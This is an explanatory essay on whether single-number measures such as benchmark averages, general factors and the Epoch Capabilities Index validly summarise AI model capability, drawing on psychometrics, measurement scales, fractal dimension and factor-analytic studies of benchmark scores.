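# Single-number measures of capability and complexity in neural networks: when they are valid and when they depend on scale

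## What must be true before one number can describe a neural network?

A single-number measure is meant to summarise the capability or complexity of a trained neural network, or of a system built on one, in one value. For example, a capability index combines a system's scores on many tests, and an intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to locate a point within a data set. Researchers, companies and regulators compare these values as they would weights or temperatures, but whether such comparisons are valid depends on the measure.

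A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule and outputs a new list. The list a layer outputs for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the desired ones. Training error is the network's error on the examples it was trained on, test error is its error on new examples, and the generalisation gap is the difference between them.

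"Model" here means a trained network or a system built on one, such as a chatbot. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, treats the outcome of any benchmark as a table with a row for each model, a column for each task and a result in each cell. For MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the table has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. The usual benchmark score is the average of one row. When the tasks involve browsing the web or repairing software, each row describes a model together with its harness (the software, tools and settings used to run it on the benchmark), because the harness accounts for a substantial part of the result.

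A number computed from such a table, or from the weights directly, has four tests to pass:

1. There is one quantity to measure, and the number tracks it.
2. The values support the comparisons that people draw from them.
3. The value stays the same when only the description of the network changes.
4. If the value depends on the resolution of the measurement, whoever reports it states the resolution.

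### Is there one quantity?

Suppose 100 language models each answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and someone ranks them by the share they get right. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, ask whether this counts as measurement. Like the share of correct answers, the height of a mercury column is only a score, but we trust it as a measurement of temperature because we understand how mercury expands with heat. We have no comparable understanding to justify concluding that a model that scores 86% is more capable than one that scores 84%. The questions may draw on several abilities at once, and the two-point difference may be noise.

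Psychologists faced this problem earlier because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for an attribute that a theory postulates and that test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is meant to measure. The paper uses the thermometer to show how a measure can be validated. People first judged by touch which objects were hotter or colder. They then found that the height of a mercury column roughly matched what they felt, that different observers agreed on its readings, and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time. The kinetic theory of gases eventually explained why. By then, people trusted the thermometer more than the sense of touch they had first checked it against.

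Cronbach and Meehl gave the name "nomological network" to the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things one can observe. Their invented "test X" shows how to use one. Test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, which would fit a test of either anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they count against the ambition reading.

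The same paper describes a case where a single number fails. An investigator builds an intelligence test from seven subtests. Scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities all correlate, but reaction time, line bisection and a test of touch share no common factor with any other subtest. Averaging all seven would still give each person a score, but that score would not measure any one thing.

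Cronbach and Meehl wanted validity reported as a degree, with bounds, rather than as a verdict. For example, if a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that does call for some creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share would then be between 36% and 84%.

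Truong and Koyejo prefer a stricter definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the world, and evidence affects only whether we know it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that this definition is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and research into network internals has mostly isolated mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. Freiesleben therefore returns to Cronbach and Meehl's web and borrows the initial web for "reasoning" from human psychology, but concedes that reasoning may relate to other capabilities differently in a language model than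 in a person.

This dispute probably matters less than it seems to for whether one number is enough. If a single capability drives a set of scores, those scores should tend to rise and fall together across models, and either camp would worry if they did not. The reverse inference, from correlated scores to a single capability, is weaker. Truong and Koyejo point out that scores can also correlate because separate skills strengthen one another, with no common source. Cronbach and Meehl warned that agreement among a test's items supports the test's validity only when the theory of the construct calls for such agreement.

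Current benchmarks often don't meet these conditions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most of the benchmarks a reader cannot rule out that a two-point gap is due to chance. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that scores can be distorted without any change in the capability, for example when test questions leak into the training data or when annotators make mistakes.

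### Which comparisons do the values support?

Even if there is a single quantity to measure, it may still be wrong to say that one model has twice as much of it as another, or that two models improved by the same amount. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurements by how all their values could be rewritten without losing information. The lowest of his four levels uses numbers only as names, like those on football shirts, and the other three matter here.

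| Measurement level | Permitted rewriting of a value x | What one may compare | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any rule that keeps the order | more or less | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | ax + b, with a positive | differences as well | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | ax, with a positive | ratios as well | temperature in kelvins, length |

Temperature shows how a ratio can depend on the choice of scale. A day at 20 °C has twice the Celsius reading of a day at 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same days are at 68 and 50 degrees, which is not a doubling. The Celsius ratio depends on where the scale's zero was placed. Equal differences remain equal on both scales. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are the same size, and in Fahrenheit both are 18 degrees. Kelvin starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful, and by that measure the warmer day is about 3.5% hotter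 (293.15 K against 283.15 K).

People usually draw stronger conclusions from ordinal values than the values support, for example by averaging them. Suppose model A scores 1 and 9 on two tests and model B scores 4 and 5. A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If the scores are only ordinal, we may replace each with its square root, because this preserves the order on both tests. B then has the higher average, about 2.12 against 2. Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, and he did not want to forbid it because it often led to useful results. But he said that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps between successive values are unequal.

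A benchmark score is a ratio measurement of correct answers, so 80% is twice as many as 40%. It doesn't show whether the model is twice as able, because the questions that separate 40% from 80% might be much easier or much harder than the rest. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which tabulates a later version of Stevens's classification of measurement scales, lists raw scores as ordinal. It lists standard scores (scores re-expressed as distances from the average) as interval, with a question mark.

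### Does the value survive a change of description?

A length can be written equally well in inches or centimetres. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises Stevens's position as a rule to use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate representation. For neural networks, the rule must cover different ways of writing the network itself as well as different units.

A measure based on the size of a network's weights, or on how much the output changes when the weights change, can give two quite different values for the same function. For example, a network with one input x and two weights w and v might output v × max(0, w × x), where the max sets negative numbers to zero. With w = 2 and v = 3, the output is 6x for any positive x and zero otherwise. Setting w = 20 and v = 0.3 gives the same output for every input, but the sum of the squared weights rises from 13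 to 400.09. The output also becomes more sensitive to v. At x = 1, raising v by 0.1 moves the output from 6 to 6.2 with the first pair of weights and from 6 to 8 with the second.

In a larger network of this kind, one can rescale each hidden unit separately without changing the function. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, also preserves the function and only reorders the list of weights. The sum of the squared weights stays the same after a swap but can change after a rescaling, so a measure can be unaffected by one function-preserving change and still depend on another.

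A researcher can avoid this problem by computing the number from the network's outputs alone, or by fixing a convention for writing the weights before measuring them. A number that fails the test can still reflect a real difference, since the two small networks above would respond differently to further training. But it describes a particular set of weights, and researchers should not quote it as a property of the function.

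Deciding whether a change is only one of description takes judgement. BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 programming tasks, has a "complete" and an "instruct" version, which present the same tasks in different prompt formats, and one model's scores differ between them. Stanford AIMS Lab interprets this as a change in which capability the benchmark measures. If that is right, the two scores should differ, and the mistake would be to report either one without naming the version. Such variants are common. The lab's collection of 84 benchmarks becomes 120 data sets when different scoring conditions are counted separately.

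### Does the value depend on the resolution?

The resolution of a measurement is the size of the smallest difference it registers, such as the length of a ruler or the radius of a neighbourhood around a data point. Many writers call this "scale", but the word has two other common uses. Stevens's scales are measurement levels. In machine learning, "scale" mostly means model size, the number of parameters (adjustable numbers, chiefly weights) or the amount of computation spent on training. The neural scaling laws that Kearns discusses predict performance from model size. "The result depends on scale" could therefore mean that it depends on the units, the resolution or the size of the model. The terms "measurement level", "resolution" and "model size" avoid this ambiguity.

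The classic case of dependence on resolution is a coastline. Lewis Fry Richardson, better known for his work on weather, collected measurements of coasts and land frontiers made by walking a pair of dividers along a map. With the dividers set to a smaller opening, they follow more of the bays and headlands, and the total comes out longer. Mandelbrot (1967), in *How long is the coast of Britain?*, took up Richardson's formula for this growth:

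L(G) = F × G^(1 − D)

G is the opening of the dividers, L(G) is the measured length, and F and D are constants for the coast in question. A frontier that looks straight on the map has D = 1, so its measured length is F for any G. South Africa's smooth coast has D = 1.02 and the west coast of Britain has D = 1.25. By the formula, halving the opening adds about 1.4% to the measured length of the South African coast and about 19% to that of the British one.

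The Koch curve, an artificial curve, shows the same thing without the irregularities of real geography. Its construction starts with a straight line of length 1 and replaces the middle third with the other two sides of an equilateral triangle standing on it. This leaves four pieces, each a third as long as the original line. The next step does the same to each of the four pieces, the step after that to the sixteen that result, and so on without end. The Koch curve is the limit of these steps.

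| Ruler | Pieces counted | Measured length | Exponent D from this row and the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1/3 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| 1/9 | 16 | 1.78 | 1.26 |
| 1/27 | 64 | 2.37 | 1.26 |

Each time the ruler used to measure a Koch curve shrinks to a third, the number of ruler lengths needed goes up fourfold and the measured length grows by a factor of 4/3, so the length never approaches a limit. A circle's measured length does approach a limit, which we call its circumference. For the Koch curve, the count grows at a fixed rate as the ruler shrinks, given by the exponent D = log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26. The same calculation gives 1 for an ordinary line (three times as many pieces when the ruler shrinks to a third) and 2 for a filled square, which is why Mandelbrot called D a dimension, though a fractional one.

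So a quantity can lack a single value and still have a stable scaling exponent. But the exponent alone does not determine a coast's length. Two coasts with the same D but different F have different lengths at every ruler size, and stating either length still requires specifying the ruler size.

The exponent is also stable only over the range where the power law holds. *Benoit Mandelbrot Books*, a page in MacTutor's online history of mathematics archive, puts that range for coastlines at hundreds of kilometres down to perhaps metres, "where geography stops and pebbles begin". Mandelbrot would claim with complete safety only that Richardson's data were compatible with a fractional dimension, and he noted that different definitions of dimension often give different values.

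The exponent fails at small scales if the Koch construction stops after three rounds, leaving 64 straight pieces, each 1/27 long. Rulers no shorter than 1/27 give the same table as before. With much shorter rulers, the measured length stays at about 2.37 and the exponent drops to 1, because the curve consists of straight lines at that scale. The problem is worse for data sets, because any finite set of points has dimension zero once the resolution is fine enough to separate them all.

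## Do AI models' test scores line up along one axis?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation also held across subjects, with a median of 0.68 for pairs from different categories, compared with 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks.

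This pattern need not come from a single capability, because developers may simply be improving several separate abilities at the same time.

### From correlations to factors

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Subtracting each column's average from its entries and dividing by its standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) puts the columns on a common scale. These standardised scores have an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1 in every column. The ordinary correlation between two benchmarks is the average, over all models, of the product of their standardised scores. It is high when the same models are above average on both. Twelve benchmarks give a correlation matrix with 12 rows and 12 columns, with 1s on the diagonal because each benchmark correlates perfectly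 with itself.

Principal component analysis replaces the twelve columns with twelve weighted sums of them. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, given that its squared weights must add up to 1. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each later component has the most variance possible under the same constraint while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and its variance is the next eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to 12, the total variance of the columns, so dividing a component's eigenvalue by 12 gives its share of that total.

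Suppose every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlates at exactly 0.79. No benchmark stands out, so the first component weights them all equally, at 1/√12 each. The variance of that sum is the total of all 144 entries in the matrix, divided by 12. Twelve entries are 1 and the other 132 are 0.79, which gives

(12 + 132 × 0.79) / 12 = 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69

or 81% of the variance. The other eleven components share the remaining 2.31 equally, at 0.21 each.

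Scores on real benchmarks come close to lining up along one axis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a snapshot of the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every model under the same test harness. The snapshot included 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component had an eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79.4% of the variance. The variance figure adds little to the correlation figure, because an average correlation of 0.79 more or less guarantees a first component near 80%, whatever caused the correlation.

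Principal components only rewrite the scores, noise included. Factor analysis adds a hypothesis about where the scores come from. With a single factor, the hypothesis is

standardised score = loading × factor value + remainder

The factor value is the model's position on an unobserved dimension. The loading is how strongly the benchmark depends on that dimension, and the remainder covers measurement error and anything specific to the benchmark. If the hypothesis holds, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, each loading would be √0.79, or about 0.89, and the factor would account for 79% of each benchmark's variance. With several factors, each benchmark has a loading on each factor.

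The general factor is the one dimension that accounts for most of the correlation between benchmarks. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a "general intelligence", g, in 1904 because people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human test batteries, so the AI figures are unusually high. Krakauer also distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which few psychologists dispute, from g as a capacity that causes the scores, which many dispute.

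### Why analysts count different numbers of factors

A table with twelve columns always yields twelve components, so an analyst needs a rule for how many to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, because they carry more variance than a single benchmark does. But when there are few models, chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis corrects for this by computing the eigenvalues of many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table. The analyst keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues in the same position.

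For Zhu's table, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its random threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. This test therefore supported one factor, as did Kaiser's rule. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a hypothesis's fit against its number of parameters, favoured four factors on the same data.

When the first factor is this large, a second has little chance of passing parallel analysis, so the fact that only one passed is weak evidence that only one exists. The first component leaves 12 − 9.53 = 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would need 1.57, nearly two thirds of that, to pass, but it has only 0.91. This is still more than four times the 0.21 that equal correlations would give, which hints at some further structure, though one odd benchmark could have the same effect.

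Published counts of the axes range from one to eight. Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Maimon and colleagues (2026) all factor-analysed benchmark scores, and Kearns and Zhu describe their results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis scores, as Zhu did. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses answers to individual questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind Epoch's capability index.

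| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | a general factor with 65.6% of the variance, plus a narrower one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 benchmarks | eight factors |
| Kearns | sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard | subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard | one factor with 72% of the common variance |
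| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | one factor with 75% of the variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | questions from 6 benchmarks | a general factor plus one for each benchmark |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | first component with about half the variance, second borderline |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | first component with 90% of the variance |
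| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | one factor; first component with 79.4% of the variance |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other. Kearns's 72% is a share of the common variance, meaning the variance that benchmarks share, and it depends on how many factors are extracted. Zhu's equivalent figure is 74.5% with three factors, but it would have been 100% by definition with only one.

Some of the disagreement over the number of factors comes from the rules for deciding how many to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, together with a threshold on cumulative variance. With 44 benchmarks, an eigenvalue of 1 is only 2.3% of the variance, and even a 60-by-44 table of random numbers has many eigenvalues above 1. Eight factors may well be too many, although 44 benchmarks can also reveal abilities that twelve benchmarks would miss.

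The result also depends on whether the analysis uses total scores or individual questions. When each benchmark contributes only a total score, anything peculiar to that benchmark is counted as unexplained variation. Hardy and colleagues analyzed many questions per benchmark and found that questions from the same benchmark correlated beyond what the general factor explained. They call a one-factor account "untenable", which seems too strong to me given their own fit statistics. On a standard index of misfit, the one-factor account scored 0.06 and their preferred account 0.05, and by a convention that Kearns cites, anything up to 0.06 is excellent.

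The gap is wider when each account predicts answers left out of the fit. The account with the benchmark factors rated a right answer above a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the account without them.

Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the models by the general factor, after controlling for variables such as model size and who had submitted the model. The overall order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

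Finally, the number of factors a study finds depends on which models it includes. The ADeLe Team, who promote a rival method that fixes 18 capabilities in advance, point out that factor analysis can find only abilities on which the models differ. If every model in a sample can parse an English sentence, or none can, that ability doesn't affect the correlations, so no factor appears for it. Burnell and colleagues' 29 models came out between June 2021 and January 2023, when models still differed in basic language modelling, and that was one of their three factors, along with reasoning and comprehension.

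Krakauer tried to track such changes over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few for a firm conclusion. When he instead added models one by one to a single sample, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

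Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor hides. But subtracting an equally weighted first component from five benchmarks pushes the average remaining correlation towards −1/4 even when only independent noise is left. Only departures from that average could be informative, such as the +0.59 correlation between a competition mathematics benchmark and a graduate-level science one, and these come from 19 models.

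### How much of the general factor is release date or model size?

Benchmark scores can correlate across models without reflecting a shared underlying ability, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary across a primary school because older children have bigger feet and know more words. If release date accounted for 79% of the variance in each of twelve benchmarks and nothing else connected them, every pair would correlate at 0.79, and the first principal component would again account for 81% of the variance.

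Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend partly on how wide a range of models each benchmark covers. One of its data sets, the time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR, covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on nearly any test. A benchmark that covers only models since December 2024 can more easily rank them differently from other benchmarks.

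For each benchmark, an analyst can fit a line that predicts score from release date and calculate the residuals, which are how far each model scores above or below the line. If the general factor reflected only release date, the residuals would not correlate across benchmarks.

Models' test scores still line up along one axis after adjusting for date. In Krakauer's five-benchmark data, date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark, so date alone would produce correlations between 0.47 and 0.72. A first component that explains 90% of the variance implies an average correlation of nearly 0.88. After the adjustment, all ten correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance.

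Zhu's larger sample gives a similar but less certain answer. Release date accounts for 50.5% of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still supported one factor. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. With one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu had set 15 points in advance as the threshold for a large effect and reports that the main result missed it. Zhu also discloses that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's figures.

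Model size raises the same problem. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for parameter count, a design choice that anyone can look up and that has no equivalent in human test-takers. According to Zhu, when Kearns fitted a curve to each test's scores against model size and subtracted it, the average correlation between tests fell substantially, from 0.64 to 0.48, but most of it remained.

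Kearns's preferred model still includes size, which influences a set of capabilities. Those capabilities determine the scores, up to measurement error. The model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach based on principal components did.

A shared trend explains part of the general factor, but probably not all of it. Neither adjustment is exact. Zhu and Krakauer both fitted straight lines, so if progress was faster in some years than in others, some of the trend remains in the residuals. A developer may also release a large and a small version of a model on the same day, and adjusting for date can't remove the correlation that arises because the small one is worse at most things. Subtracting the trend also removes real differences in capability, because newer models are more capable.

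Even if a general factor remained after every adjustment, we still wouldn't know what caused it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want all of the abilities.

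Epoch's second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at operating computers and completing office tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end all came from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding (multi-step programming tasks), and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. But this component was only borderline in a parallel analysis, and Epoch had to estimate missing scores to compute it.

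In a deep world, the general factor should predict a model's results even on new tasks that no developer has worked on, but in a contingent world it can do so only while developers keep working on all kinds of tasks at once.

### One factor, but better predictions with three

Some benchmarks, called "economic" benchmarks, imitate paid work, and buyers may want to know whether they measure anything that a general score leaves out. Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are of this kind. GDPval has judges compare outputs on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 uses command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test customer-service and banking agents that use software tools. Zhu tested for this extra information in two ways.

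The structural test was whether the four form a factor of their own. Zhu's criterion, set beforehand, was that parallel analysis of the date-adjusted scores should support a factor on which each of the four loaded at least 0.40 and higher than on any other factor. Only one factor passed parallel analysis, so there was no separate economic factor and the test failed.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks did load on the same one, at 0.84, 1.01, 0.54 and 0.50. But a set of hard terminal tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding also loaded on it, at 0.82, as did a knowledge benchmark that penalises made-up answers, at 0.69. "Economic" may therefore be the wrong name for what these benchmarks have in common.

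In the predictive test, Zhu predicted models' scores on one economic benchmark from their scores on the other eleven, summarised either as a plain average or as three factor scores. Zhu fitted the prediction rule on four fifths of the models and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every model had been held out once. Each time, Zhu re-estimated the factors without the held-out models so that no information about them could leak into the prediction.

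The average alone accounted for 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 80.8%. Compared with the average alone, the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. For τ²-Bench alone, the interval for the reduction included zero.

These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and penalises large weights. Elastic net, another linear method, gave nearly the same gain, 0.036. The result reversed under two methods built from decision trees, which split the models into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. Using three factors instead of the average raised the error by 0.23 under random forests and by 0.18 under gradient boosting, and the error rose on all four benchmarks.

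The reversal probably has more to do with the tree methods than with the benchmarks. Trees need a lot of data, 96 models is a small sample, and the trees predicted worse than ridge regression even from the plain average. It is reasonable to give the linear result more weight because it fitted best, but Zhu's plan had not specified a method or committed to choosing one by fit.

The two tests can disagree because their thresholds are so different. A new factor counts only if its eigenvalue is above 1.57, but a predictive gain of a few hundredths is enough if it is consistent across models. The gain also does not show that economic benchmarks are special. Using three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks too, by 0.048 on average, and each economic benchmark was predicted partly from the other three. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four at once.

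Using one number for a rough ranking therefore loses little information, but the average discards some information that helps predict how a model will do on a particular kind of work. Zhu adds that a buyer should compare models released around the same time, because a ranking of models from different periods largely reflects their release dates.

### Do people fit on the same axis?

Every sample so far consisted of AI models. People do not fit on the same axis, so it cannot show when models overtake them. Most people find the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark easy and score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Epoch's index gives each model one capability and each benchmark one difficulty, so it cannot rank the puzzles as easier than the science questions for people but harder for those models.

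Haznitrama and colleagues found similar reversals within single tasks when they gave three neuropsychology tests to ten models and groups of 9 to 11 people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. People scored 0.900 out of 1 from memory and 0.981 when they could see their earlier moves, so remembering accounted for much of their difficulty. The models could always see their earlier moves, but several still scored near zero on the harder version with images. Adding a text description with no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989.

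Yet across the ten models, the combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks. A test can correlate with the general factor among models even though models and people find different parts of it hard. Scores on one part of the tests, the visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average.

A four-axis version of Epoch's index, from August 2026, is meant to accommodate both groups. It treats nine levels of human expertise, from average people to committees of specialists, as test-takers alongside the models. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a difficulty and four loadings, which weight the abilities. The expected score starts at what random guessing would earn and rises along an S-shaped curve as the weighted sum of abilities passes the difficulty.

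The resulting axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering benchmarks. In that fit, the best models had a 0.85 to 0.95 probability of being above each human level on scientific knowledge. They were about level with a skilled generalist on agentic work, and probably above the average person but below experts on abstract puzzles. People also scored higher than the models on the older benchmarks, but that comparison means little because nobody had run the benchmarks that define this axis on recent models.

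The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a one-axis version, which is good evidence that one axis is too few for people and models together. The evidence for these particular four axes is much weaker. Only 6% of the table's cells had scores, and repeated runs produced different axes until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels low enough on the agentic axis to change the forecast of when models would pass them.

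## How does a capability index turn many test scores into one number?

Ranking models across many benchmarks requires a rule for combining their scores. Epoch AI fits a curve that relates each model's capability to each benchmark's difficulty, Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average, and some leaderboards compute Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons. The choice of rule can change which model ranks first, even when the test results are the same.

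### Fitting capability and difficulty together

The four-axis index described above extends a simpler one with a single axis, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how steeply its score rises with capability. The link function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

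Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still separate models very differently. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

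Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated all of them at once. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill just under a fifth of the 6,802 cells in the full table. An algorithm adjusted the values to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. They also added a small penalty on large values, a technique called regularisation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which covers separate indices for fields such as mathematics, writes out the quantity to minimise:

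sum of (predicted − observed)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all squared C, D and α)

M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. The penalty helps when the scores alone don't determine a value. For example, if every model scores zero on a benchmark, a difficulty of 1,000 fits as well as 10, and the penalty favours the smaller number.

An index can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks if other models were tested on both. Suppose an old model was tested only on benchmark X and scored 50%, and a new model was tested only on benchmark Y and scored 88%. A third model was tested on both and scored 88% on X and 50% on Y. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, a score of 50% puts a model level with the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 88% puts it 2 units above, because σ(2) is 0.88. The third model is therefore 2 units above X and level with Y, so Y is 2 units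 harder than X. The old model is level with X and the new model is 2 units above Y, so the new model is 4 units above the old one.

That answer depends on the third model's scores. If leaked questions had raised its score on X to 95%, it would appear 3 units above X, and the gap between the old and new models would be estimated at 5 units, although neither had changed. With many linking models, one inflated score distorts the estimate less.

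The test scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. With α = 1, C = 2 and D = 1, the expected score is 73%. Adding 100 to both C and D leaves it at 73%, and so does doubling both and halving α. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by assigning WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

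The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two points determine the conversion from the raw scale. With the paper's values, one raw unit becomes about 24 index points and GPT-4 scores about 125. These figures are approximate because the paper's value is for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Epoch's staff specify medium effort in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the raw scale but 20% higher on the index, so ratios between scores aren't meaningful, as with temperatures in Celsius. This doesn't settle whether equal gaps between scores mean equal gains in capability.

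Epoch has since replaced the least-squares fit for the general index with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The published number is the average of that range, with a 90% interval. The new fit also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. The two anchor models' values are fixed by definition, so they have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. By June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch refits the whole index with each new result, so a model's value can shift slightly without new data about that model.

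Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture capability, but assume for simplicity that it can. Predictions based on this assumption matched the benchmark scores fairly well. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These scores were used in the fit, so they are easier to predict than new ones.

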